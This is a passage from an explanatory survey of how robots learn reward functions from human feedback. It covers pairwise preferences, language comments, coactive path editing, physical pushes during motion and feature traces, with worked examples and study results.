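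The robot can learn β or δ along with the weights, but this takes more computation. Bıyık and colleagues tested this for δ, using simulated teachers whose thresholds varied between 0 and 2. Learning was slower than with a known δ but faster than without the "about equal" option. They did not test what happens if the robot assumes a wrong β.

A wrong set of features is harder to repair. Sadigh notes that the learned reward may then never converge to the true one. If the teacher in the cup example rejects a path because it passes over the laptop, the robot will attribute the rejection to height or tilt. Active selection doesn't prevent this, because it chooses questions that distinguish between the robot's existing hypotheses, and none of them include the laptop.

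Neural networks can learn from images without a list of features, but they usually need many more answers. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process as a compromise. This model doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. It assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, and it estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which active selection needs. A person still has to choose which measurements to use as inputs.

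### Telling the robot what to change

A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. Real answers yield less, as the cup example shows. A choice among four videos could yield two bits, but the teacher would have to watch all four. A better starting belief also reduces the number of questions needed, and *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* obtains one from demonstrations.

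In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the teacher watches one trajectory and types a comment such as "move farther from the stove" instead of choosing between trajectories. If the arm carries the cup along C and the teacher asks it to keep the cup more upright, the comment shows that tilt matters, because a teacher with weights (−1, 0) would have no reason to make it. It also suggests that tilt is a bigger problem than height.

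Before the robot can use such comments, it has to learn what they mean. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, whether or not the difference was an improvement. One network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and a pretrained language model turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$. Training reduces the loss

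$$\ell = -\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\psi^\top(\phi_2 - \phi_1)\big)}$$

which is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change between the trajectories. "Move higher" thus becomes a direction that leads from lower movements to higher ones.

When a teacher comments on a trajectory, the algorithm adds $\psi$ to $\phi$ to get the vector of an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then trains a reward model with the usual pairwise formula, as if the teacher had preferred the imaginary trajectory to the real one. It also treats the requested improvement as better than the improvements other sentences would have produced, because the teacher could have asked for those instead. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone, and the reward model learned faster than it did from choices between two trajectories.

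Ten people tried the method on a real arm that had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 comments and answered 20 comparisons, and rated the robot's best trajectory after every five. Half started with comments and half with comparisons. Ratings over the whole session were significantly higher with comments (p < 0.05). A comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison on average, including typing. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient and six found comments convenient.

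Both methods used randomly chosen trajectories, so the study doesn't show whether comments would beat comparisons selected for information gain. Yang and colleagues leave active selection for language to future work. The training sentences came from a short list of features, such as speed and distance from the pan, which a language model expanded into hundreds of phrasings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can only use feedback about objects that appeared in its training data.

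*Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık's outline of a 2025 conference talk, still describes comparisons as needing a lot of data and presents language and active querying as remedies. The 2026 system by Torne and colleagues gets more information from each pair without using full sentences as feedback, since a pair judged on five criteria can yield up to five bits.

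## Editing a planned path on a screen or by hand: coactive learning

In the comparisons so far, the robot supplied both paths. If it only shows paths that tilt the cup, the teacher can pick the less tilted one but can't show the robot an upright one. In *coactive learning*, the robot proposes a path and the teacher returns a better one, though not necessarily the best possible. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) developed this for systems such as search engines, where a user who clicks only on the second and fourth results has in effect returned a better ranking. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied it to robot arms.

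### Clicking on a path or moving part of it

Jain and colleagues worked with a Baxter robot at a grocery checkout and a PR2 in a household setting. For each task, a motion planner generates varied collision-free paths, and the reward model ranks them. The teacher watches the result in a simulator, so a bad early proposal doesn't endanger anyone. The teacher then accepts the top path or improves it.

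In *re-ranking*, the teacher goes through the robot's best paths in order on a tablet and clicks the first one that is better than the one ranked first. In *zero-G* feedback, the teacher corrects a *waypoint*, one of the positions that define the path. Baxter's arms become weightless when somebody holds the wrist, so the teacher can easily steer the arm to a better position. For example, if the robot plans to carry a knife close to some flowers, the teacher moves the middle waypoint away from them. The PR2 has no weightless mode, so its teachers drag the waypoint in an on-screen 3D viewer.

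Re-ranking only works if the list contains a better path than the one ranked first. When all the top paths tilt the cup and the first one tilts it least, the teacher has nothing to click on and the robot learns nothing. Jain and colleagues recommend moving a waypoint in that case, at the start of training, or when a good path has one small error.

### Adding one path's features and subtracting the other's

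The reward is linear, as in the cup example. If $y$ is the proposed path, $\bar y$ the teacher's improved path and $\phi$ the list of a path's features, the algorithm changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y)$$

The update adds weight to features that are larger in the improved path than in the proposed one and takes weight from those that are smaller. If the teacher accepts the proposal, the two paths are the same and the weights don't change. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this algorithm the *preference perceptron*.

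Suppose the robot with the cup starts with weights of zero, so that all three paths tie, and happens to propose C:

| Round | Robot proposes | Teacher returns | Change in (height, tilt) weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | (+0.45, −0.4) | (0.45, −0.4) |
| 2 | A | B | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.05, −0.4) |
| 3 | B | B (accepts) | none | (−0.05, −0.4) |

From the first edit, the robot learns that tilt is bad, but also that height is good, because A is higher than C. The robot therefore proposes A, the highest path, and the second edit corrects the mistake. The final weights make tilt eight times as important as height, when the true ratio is two, but they rank all three paths correctly.

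In the preference learning described earlier, a surprising choice changes the reward model more than an expected one. The preference perceptron always adds the whole difference in features, however expected the edit was. It doesn't need an estimate of β, so a wrong estimate can't affect it, but it gives a slip of the hand as much weight as a careful edit of the same size. It also doesn't separate the parts of an edit that the teacher intended from the parts they didn't, a problem the next section covers.

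For their features, Jain and colleagues labeled each object with attributes such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. For each pair of attributes, the reward model has separate weights for the distance between the carried object and objects near its path, and for whether it passes directly over them. A teacher who steers a cup of water around a laptop can teach the robot something about liquids and electronics in general. Another 75 features describe the bend of the arm, the tilt and wobble of the object, and its distance from surrounding surfaces.

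When Jain and colleagues tested each group of features separately on the checkout tasks, the features describing the object's own motion came closest to the performance of the full set. Object attributes are more useful for preferences that depend on what an object is, but the researchers supplied these attributes by hand and assumed complete knowledge of the scene. A robot in a kitchen would have to recognise by itself that an object on the table is electronic.

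### How much better the edit has to be

Coactive learning comes with a guarantee about *regret*, which here means the difference in true return between the best path and the one the robot proposes, averaged over all rounds of teaching. The guarantee depends on how much of that difference the teacher's edits remove. Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if every edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap:

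$$R^*(\bar y) - R^*(y) \ge \alpha\,\big[R^*(y^*) - R^*(y)\big]$$

Here $R^*$ is the teacher's true return, $y^*$ is the best path, and α lies between 0 and 1. In the cup example, the gap between C and B is 0.85. The edit from C to A gains 0.35, which closes 41% of that gap, and the edit from A to B closes the rest. α appears only in the analysis, so the algorithm doesn't need its value.

Real teachers sometimes make a path worse. The analysis therefore subtracts a slack term $\xi$ from the right-hand side, which is large enough in each round to cover any shortfall. After $T$ rounds, the average regret is at most

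$$\frac{2C\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

where $\lVert w^* \rVert$ is the length of the true weight vector and no path's feature vector is longer than $C$. If the edits are strictly α-informative, the second term is zero, and four times as many rounds halve the bound.

The proof starts from the fact that the robot proposes the path with the highest score under its current weights, so the teacher's path can't score higher under them. An update therefore never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point, and their length after $T$ rounds is at most $2C\sqrt{T}$. Each edit also increases the dot product of the learned weights and the true weights $w^*$ by exactly as much as it improves the path's true score. This dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the improvements add up to at most $2C\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{T}$.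 This total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average improvement must shrink. Since each improvement is at least a fraction α of the robot's regret in that round, the average regret shrinks too.

The argument uses only the sum of the improvements, so the condition need only hold on average over the edits the teacher might make. The guarantee then applies to the expected regret. Suppose a teacher who wants to turn A into B succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise twists the cup and produces C. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.33, or 66% of the gap, so the feedback has an expected α of 0.66. If a teacher's edits fall short on average, for example because a screen makes the cup look upright when it isn't, the slack terms don't disappear and the regret may never reach zero.

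Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive algorithm can guarantee a faster rate in general, even if the teacher returns the best option every time. Modest edits therefore multiply the regret bound by 1/α but don't change its rate. In a simulated search task, feedback with α = 0.1 led to more regret than feedback with α = 1, but much less than ten times more, because many of the weak edits were better than the minimum α = 0.1 requires.

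The bound doesn't explain why a robot might learn from five edits. In the cup example, with α = 0.41, the bound is higher than the worst possible regret for about the first hundred rounds, although the robot found the best path after two edits. The proof also requires the robot to propose the best-scoring path of all, but the planner only samples some paths. The requirement holds for re-ranking, because the user picks a path from the robot's own list, but moving a waypoint by hand can create a path that the planner never sampled and that the current weights would have scored higher than the proposed one.

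Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's feedback really is an improvement, using data from 16 students who had answered questions with Google. The ranking implied by a student's clicks was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, and in most of the others the clicks implied no change. This remained true when the experimenters had deliberately shown worse results. Jain and colleagues report no such measurement for edits to robot paths.

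### Why an edit isn't a demonstration

To test the method on more data than a few teachers could provide, Jain and colleagues collected expert ratings from 1 to 5 for 1,300 checkout paths and 2,100 household paths. The algorithms never saw these ratings. One of the measures, nDCG@1, divides the rating of the path the robot ranks first by the rating of the best path available. The results below are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, for robots that had no earlier training:

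| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free path, no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| MMP-online | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

If the best path were rated 5, a score of 0.89 would mean the robot's choice was rated about 4.5, and a score of 0.45 would mean about 2.3.

MMP-online is a version of Maximum Margin Planning, a method for learning from expert demonstrations. It received the same kind of feedback as the preference perceptron but treated every edited path as the best possible one. In the cup example, when the teacher improves C to A, MMP-online looks for weights that score A above every other path, including B, by a margin. When the teacher then improves A to B, it looks for weights that score B above A. It retrains on all the earlier feedback in each round, so the contradictions accumulate. The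 preference perceptron learns only that A is better than C and that B is better than A, both of which are true.

Jain and colleagues adapted this baseline themselves, though they chose one of its settings in hindsight to give it an advantage. Their result shows that treating an edit as a demonstration hurts performance, but not how well Maximum Margin Planning would do with good demonstrations. The gap between the two methods varied with the task. In household tasks that mainly depend on how the robot moves an object, such as pouring, MMP-online scored 0.83 and the preference perceptron 0.93. In household tasks with a person nearby, they scored 0.36 and 0.78.

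A robot that had learned from similar tasks started out better on a new one, even when both the object and its surroundings had changed. Robots without that training caught up after more feedback. On average, the preference perceptron needed about five rounds of feedback on a new task to overtake a model that was trained directly on expert ratings and could not learn from the new feedback.

A linear score limits what the system can learn, however much feedback the user gives. In Shivaswamy and Joachims' search experiment, the regret levelled off above zero when the simulated user followed real relevance ratings that no linear model could fit. Jain and colleagues use a large set of features, which reduces this problem for robot paths but doesn't remove it.

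### Five teachers at the checkout

Five undergraduates who were not involved in the project taught Baxter ten checkout tasks of increasing difficulty. They could use re-ranking and zero-G edits as they liked, and continued until they were satisfied with the robot's top path. Afterwards, they rated the paths their own robot had learned and those the other teachers' robots had learned, from 1 to 5:

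| Teacher | Re-rankings per task | Zero-G edits per task | Minutes per task | Rating of own result | Rating of others' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

On average, a task took about three re-rankings, two zero-G edits and 5.5 minutes. In one example, Baxter first planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, but after six pieces of feedback it carried the bowl around them. The study gives only weak evidence that the robots learned personal taste, since two of the five teachers rated the other robots' paths higher than their own robot's.

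Jain and colleagues conjecture from these counts that re-ranking is easier than moving the arm. The teachers relied on re-ranking for easy tasks and used more zero-G edits as the tasks got harder, because an edit can fix a bad waypoint precisely. But the five teachers had both interfaces, so the counts show which they chose and don't measure how well either works alone. Jain and colleagues also don't report how long each kind of feedback took, and a teacher may click three times because each click achieves little.

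Only two people taught the PR2, because teaching it required experience with the 3D viewer. They gave about as much feedback per task as the Baxter teachers, but found it difficult to drag the robot's joints into the position they wanted, so Jain and colleagues report no training times for them. Users in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, a 2026 comparison of teaching by hand, joystick and gesture, had similar trouble with the joystick, which they found useful for large movements but less convenient for precise orientation. They described guiding the arm by hand as intuitive and able to express every motion.

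### Moving the editor into the room

Much recent work on path editing is meant to remove the screen's main disadvantage, that a person has to translate between a flat picture and a real space. In *MRReP*, Taki, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026) measured the effect of this translation. They taped paths onto a floor and asked 16 people to reproduce them for a wheeled robot. Each person drew once on the floor with hand gestures while wearing a mixed-reality headset, and once on a map with a mouse.

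For a path with several turns, the headset drawings had a median overlap score of 83% with the target, compared with 57% for the mouse. Participants also found the headset easier to use and less demanding, even though their arms got tired and it misread some gestures. But drawing a straight path took longer with the headset, a median of 53 seconds compared with 30 for the mouse. Tape marked the exact path to draw, so the experiment measures how accurately people can express a path they already have in mind. The robot follows the drawing but does not learn anything from it for the next path.

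The headset may help more with arms, whose waypoints also need a height and an orientation. *ROS2MR* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues in which people created and edited robot motions by placing waypoints. More of them completed the tasks with the mixed-reality interface, and they took less time. The input device also matters. In *Optimizing Robot Programming* (2025), 30 people controlled an arm in mixed reality. They were fastest and reported the least mental demand when the hand-held controller had a 3D-printed gripper attached. They did worse with thumbsticks, which move the gripper indirectly.

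But some interfaces display a plan in the room without letting users edit it. *ERUPT* (2025), an open toolkit for headsets, lets users move obstacles, set the start and end of a motion and inspect the planned path. The paper lists letting users correct that path as future work.

### Drawing on the robot's camera image

Other systems let the teacher draw on a camera image, and a learned model works out how to move the joints. A drawing on one image doesn't show depth, so in *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) people draw the path on two camera views, and a network turns the pair into a 3D path for the arm to follow. The robot starts learning from these drawings as demonstrations. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), the robot instead draws first, using boxes, points and arrows on the image to show what it is about to do, and the user can move or redraw them before the arm acts. Reviewing a drawing takes three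 to five seconds per sub-task.

*RoboPocket* (2026) shows a policy's predicted path in a phone's camera view as a chain of virtual coins, angled to show how the gripper would turn. The user then follows the path or records a better one with the phone, without a robot present. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), an operator with a headset sees where the gripper is about to go and can take over before it makes an error.

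*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines drawing with further learning. While the robot works, the user draws a line or a target point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft of the arm's movement. The system then adds noise to the draft, and the robot's own policy, which generates actions by removing noise, refines it. The arm follows the draft exactly if no noise is added, but the policy ignores the draft if noise replaces it completely. The system adds little noise to the start of the movement and more to each later part, so control passes gradually from the user to the policy.

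In a test with bread that could go into a pot or either of two toaster slots, this raised the average task progress of π0.5, a large pretrained policy, from 60% to between 72% and 90%, depending on the target. For all three policies tested, the robot followed the user's instruction after at least 97% of interventions, counting any movement in the right direction as a success. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress with the bread as experienced users, but had to intervene more often.

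Zou and colleagues then retrained the policies on the steered attempts. For π0.5, two to three rounds reduced the average number of interventions across three tasks from 2.86 to 1.60. Unlike the preference perceptron, the policy copies the steered attempts, so their quality matters. Some successful attempts contained detours or repeated grasps, and training on 20 randomly chosen successes made the robot's movements more jittery. Training worked better on all three tasks when the 20 successes resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take much longer than them. This filter needs expert demonstrations, which coactive learning was designed to do without.

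## Pushing the arm while it works: learning from physical corrections

Someone who sees the arm carrying a full cup too high may reach out and press it down while it moves, rather than edit its path beforehand or between attempts. Most robots respond with *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if springs held it to its planned path. The arm yields to the hand, which makes contact safer, but the person has to press the whole way to the shelf to keep the cup low.

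Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan developed an arm that instead changes its plan when a person pushes it. They reason that if a person has to push the arm off its path, the reward model that produced the path is probably wrong too. They published the method in 2017 and 2018, and Losey and colleagues give the full account.

### From one push to a new path

Losey and colleagues describe the situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot can measure the positions of its joints but not the weights $w$ in the teacher's reward function. At each moment, the teacher's reward is

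$$r = w \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where φ is the list of features, $u$ is the teacher's push and λ is a positive constant. The last term means that the teacher would rather not have to push at all. The noisy choice model connects the push to the weights, since it makes a push more likely if it leads to a high return under the teacher's true weights.

An exact solution would give the robot the best response to every push, but it takes far too long to compute while somebody is holding the arm. The robot instead plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never relies on the teacher's help or tries an action just to see how the teacher reacts. It also keeps only its best estimate of the weights, unlike the active learning methods that maintain a whole belief, and it compares complete paths instead of single actions.

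A push happens at one moment, so the robot has to work out what path the teacher would like. It does this by spreading the push along its planned path $\xi_r$:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here $U$ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix $A$ determines its shape. In the experiments, $A$ links each waypoint to its neighbours. Without these links, only the pushed waypoint would move, and the path would have a spike. Suppose a path has five waypoints between its two fixed ends, and a push moves the middle one down by 6 cm. The waypoints on either side then move down by 4 cm, and the outer two by 2 cm.

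The robot assumes that the bent path $\xi_h$ is better than the planned one, and it changes the weights by the difference in their features:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big]$$

Φ stands for the features summed over a path, and α is the step size. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and follows it until the next push.

With α = 1, this is the same update as the preference perceptron in coactive learning, so that algorithm's regret bound is relevant here too. Losey and colleagues derive the update differently, starting from the noisy choice model. The model's denominator sums over every path the teacher could have pushed for, which is too many to compute, so they approximate it around the planned path. The log probability of the push then grows in proportion to the difference in return between $\xi_h$ and $\xi_r$, and a prior that favours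 weights near the earlier estimate keeps the change in weights small.

The robot replans the whole path from the start, even though the arm has already covered part of it. If each new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist the teacher's hand, so the teacher could not feel where the robot planned to go or whether it needed another push.

The robot could also follow the bent path without learning weights. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where a robot carries a cup around a laptop. The robot that learned weights followed the right path by itself after four corrections. The other robot needed more, because each correction only fixed the path locally. Learned weights also affect parts of the task that the teacher hasn't reached yet, so if the teacher pushes the robot away from one obstacle, it will also keep further away from the next.

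Their simulations suggest that the approximations worsen performance only slightly. In a task simple enough for a fuller solution, with only two possible values for the unknown weight, the fast method had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller one.

### A learning arm and a compliant arm

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on a real arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and did one thing wrong: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Every participant worked with both the learning arm and an arm that only yielded and went back to its path. With the learning arm, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's behaviour was closer to what the task required (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated both arms on seven-point scales, on which higher is better:

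| Scale | Compliant arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how I wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response to corrections was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response to corrections was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences on the first three scales were significant (p < 0.0001), but neither predictability rating improved significantly. One participant thought a hard enough push sometimes switched the robot into another mode, in which it did the task correctly.

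The experimenters, not the participants, chose what to teach. They showed each person the desired path and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. The learning arm had just one unknown weight, for the feature that was wrong in that task. So the study shows that people can convey one assigned preference by pushing, but not that they can teach an arm their own preferences. The large gap in understanding is also unsurprising, because the compliant arm couldn't learn at all. Comparing the learning arm with another arm that learns would have been a harder test.

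### How an accidental twist spills the cup

When the reward model has several unknown weights, the robot also has to decide which of them a push concerns. Suppose the arm is carrying the cup along path A, which has a height of 0.8 and a tilt of 0.1. The teacher presses the arm down but also twists it a little, and the bent path has a height of 0.4 and a tilt of 0.2. The features have changed by (−0.4, +0.1). If the weights start at zero and α = 1, the new weights are (−0.4, +0.1), so the robot has learned that low is good and that tilting is good too. It now ranks the paths as follows:

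| Path | True return | Learned return, both weights updated | Learned return, only height updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.11 | **−0.12** |
| C | −1.35 | **−0.09** | −0.14 |

The robot switches to C, the worst path of the three, and spills the drink. Yet the push itself improved the path, raising the true return from −1.0 for A to −0.8 for the bent path. Losey and colleagues call the change in the tilt weight *unintended learning*. The teacher can undo it with another push. If that push turns C into B, the weights become (−0.45, −0.3) and the robot chooses B. But the second push takes extra work and may have side effects of its own.

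Their remedy is to assume that the teacher means to change only one feature at any moment. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example that feature is height, so the weights become (−0.4, 0) and the robot chooses B straight away. The teacher can still correct the tilt with a later push.

This *one-at-a-time* rule is a shortcut. In the full version, the robot would work out how adjusting each weight separately changes its best path, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push. That takes too long, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The rule also depends on how the designer scales the features. If the tilt values were ten times as large, the same twist would count as a change of 1, more than the 0.4 for height. The robot would then update only the tilt weight, in the wrong direction, and choose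 C again. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues scale all their features to have the same sensitivity.

They first tested the rule on a simulated teacher who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body. On average, this teacher had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps with the one-at-a-time rule and 5.24 when the robot updated all the weights at once. With a teacher who made no mistakes, both robots behaved the same. The simulation shows that the rule works against the kind of error it was designed for, but it doesn't test whether real people make that error.

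### One feature or all of them?

In the second study, 12 people corrected a real arm whose reward model included path length, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's angle. In one task, only the weight for distance from the table was wrong. In the other, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had to correct both features.

When both features needed correcting, the one-at-a-time rule produced final weights closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001) and a path that was better in both height and cup angle. When only the height was wrong, the rule preserved the cup's angle, but the learned height ended up significantly further from the target than when the robot updated all the weights at once (p < 0.001).

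One possible reason is that the rule sometimes discards the part of a push that the teacher meant. If a push lowers the cup by 0.1 but tilts it by 0.2, the one-at-a-time robot learns only about tilt, and learns the wrong thing. A robot that updates everything makes the same mistake about tilt but also learns something about height.

In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also felt that the robot understood their corrections better and that they had less to undo. But these ratings may be biased, because the experimenters had told participants which version they were using and how it worked. The two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard participants pushed, or in the overall quality of the paths the arm took during the session. The rule mainly improved the final reward model, so it would matter most for a robot that repeats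 the task.

### Pushes that only make sense together

Sometimes a push has a side effect that the teacher notices but can't avoid. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong end of a table. The teacher can guide only one arm at a time, so pushing the first arm in the right direction squeezes or stretches the bag. Pushing the second arm then restores its shape.

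A robot that treats the two pushes as unrelated may infer from the first that the teacher doesn't mind a squashed bag. Suppose the first push increases squeezing by one unit and the second reduces it by the same amount, and the robot doesn't replan in between. The weight update described above raises the weight for squeezing and then lowers it back to its original value, so the reward model doesn't record that the teacher tried to protect the bag.

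Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. After $K$ pushes $u_1, \dots, u_K$, which have bent the path into $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_K$ in turn, the score under weights $w$ is

$$D(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \rho^{K-i} R(\xi_i; w) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_i \rVert^2$$

where ρ makes earlier paths count for less and λ is the cost of effort. The robot then compares this with $D^*(w)$, the highest score that any sequence of $K$ pushes could have reached under the same weights:

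$$P(\text{pushes} \mid w) \approx \exp\big(D(w) - D^*(w)\big)$$

If the teacher cares about the bag, the first push lowers the score, but it also lowers the best possible score, because even a perfect teacher can't move both arms at once. The pushes therefore still look sensible. If the teacher didn't care about the bag, the effort of restoring its shape would be wasted, and the pushes would look much less likely. The algorithm finds $D^*$ by trying random timings for the pushes and optimising the force of each. This is slow, so Li and colleagues do it before the task starts, for several possible sets of weights. During the task, the robot only has to compute $D$.

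Nine people corrected two real robot arms, five times each, and the robot had to identify their objective from three candidates. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence and 31% when it treated each push as independent. Guessing would give 33%, so the independent method did no better than chance. A third method, which waited until the end and used only the final path, was right 53% of the time.

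In an earlier experiment, 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of corrections, because people could fix nearly everything. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final path was much less informative. Reasoning about sequences therefore seems most valuable when the teacher can't fix one thing without temporarily making another worse. In both experiments, the researchers again told participants what objective to aim for, and choosing among a few prepared objectives is much easier than estimating weights that could take any value.

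### When the robot lacks the feature

Like a robot that learns from preferences, a robot that learns from pushes misinterprets feedback about a feature it lacks. If height is its only feature and the teacher turns the cup upright, the robot will treat any small movement up or down as a correction to height. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because the robot still has to choose from the features it has.

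In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) want the robot to detect when none of its features explains a push, instead of only finding the best-fitting feature weights.

They do this by estimating β, the reliability parameter in the noisy choice model, separately for each push. Normally, a low β means that the teacher is careless. Bobu and colleagues treat it as a sign that the robot doesn't understand what the teacher is doing. The robot looks at how the push $u$ changed the features it knows, and calculates the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

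$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. If the robot only knows about height, and the teacher presses down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, the squared size of the push is 10. Pressing straight down with a force of 3 would have had the same effect on height, at a squared size of 9. The difference is 1. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the difference is 16, and $\hat\beta$ is 16 times lower. All that extra effort must have had some other purpose, or the teacher was clumsy.

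To learn which values of $\hat\beta$ are suspiciously low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people after telling each which feature to correct. The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows, and multiplies the weight update by that probability, so a push that probably concerns an unknown feature hardly changes the weights.

Another 12 people corrected a real arm, with the objective again set by the experimenters. When the robot knew the relevant feature, the new method did about as well as one that always made the full update. When the feature was missing, the new method led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. But they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task. This makes sense, because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't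 teach it to hold the cup upright.

The method fails when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm through a complete movement while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked. Some of the movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and from these the robot confidently inferred that people cared about the laptop. This error is more likely when the reward model has more features, because almost any push will fit one of them. The robot also can't tell whether $\hat\beta$ is low because a feature is missing or because its model of how people make mistakes is wrong.

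### Teaching the missing feature

When the robot detects that its existing features can't explain a push, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has it request *feature traces* from the teacher. If the push was about the laptop, the teacher places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. Each trace shows only how the missing feature's value falls from high to low, not how to do the task.

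A neural network learns the feature from comparisons between states, using the same pairwise formula as preference learning. Every state in a trace should have a higher value than the states after it. The starting points of different traces should have equal values, and so should the end points. A little teaching therefore produces a lot of training data, with ten traces of 11 states each giving 640 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward model and returns to the original push. It updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most, which should now be the new one.

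In tests with an expert on a seven-joint arm, and in a user study in simulation, this required less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and the learned rewards generalised better. But Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, because the two were often correlated by chance. A person therefore still had to choose the inputs for each feature, using only positions for features such as the distance to the laptop, and only orientations for keeping the cup upright.

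*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The teacher explains each feature separately, then how the features combine. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot can name the feature it is uncertain about before it asks for demonstrations. The hypothesis is that people then give more useful demonstrations.

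Feature traces can be ambiguous too. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop. Some preferences don't involve the arm at all, such as wanting the cup and laptop further apart, and no arm movement alone can show them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) therefore let the teacher change the scene. The robot repeats the same movement in extended reality while the teacher moves virtual objects until the movement is acceptable. Since the arm's path stays the same, the edit must concern the object that moved.

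The test used a laptop that the arm should avoid and a cup next to it that didn't matter. When trained on traces made by moving the arm, every model marked the area around both objects as bad, not just the area around the laptop. When trained on traces made by moving the laptop, one model learned roughly the right feature. This model was given a description of how the gripper relates to each object, including the object's type and attributes. Two models that had to work out these relations themselves marked too large an area, but they were better at learning that the laptop only matters when the arm is carrying an open cup.

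Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves, so nobody has yet tested whether ordinary users would find scene edits natural. They still recommend correcting the robot for preferences that scene edits can't show, such as how fast the arm should move or how it should bend.

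## Taking the controls during training: corrections for neural policies

Losey and colleagues' arm follows a planned path, which a person can change by pushing the arm. Many robots now work without such a plan. Instead, a neural network receives the latest camera images and outputs the next small movement, many times a second. To correct a robot like this, the teacher watches it work, takes the controls when something goes wrong, steers it back on course and lets go. This kind of correction, called a *takeover*, gives the learner a series of states and the action the person chose in each.

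### From copying to practising

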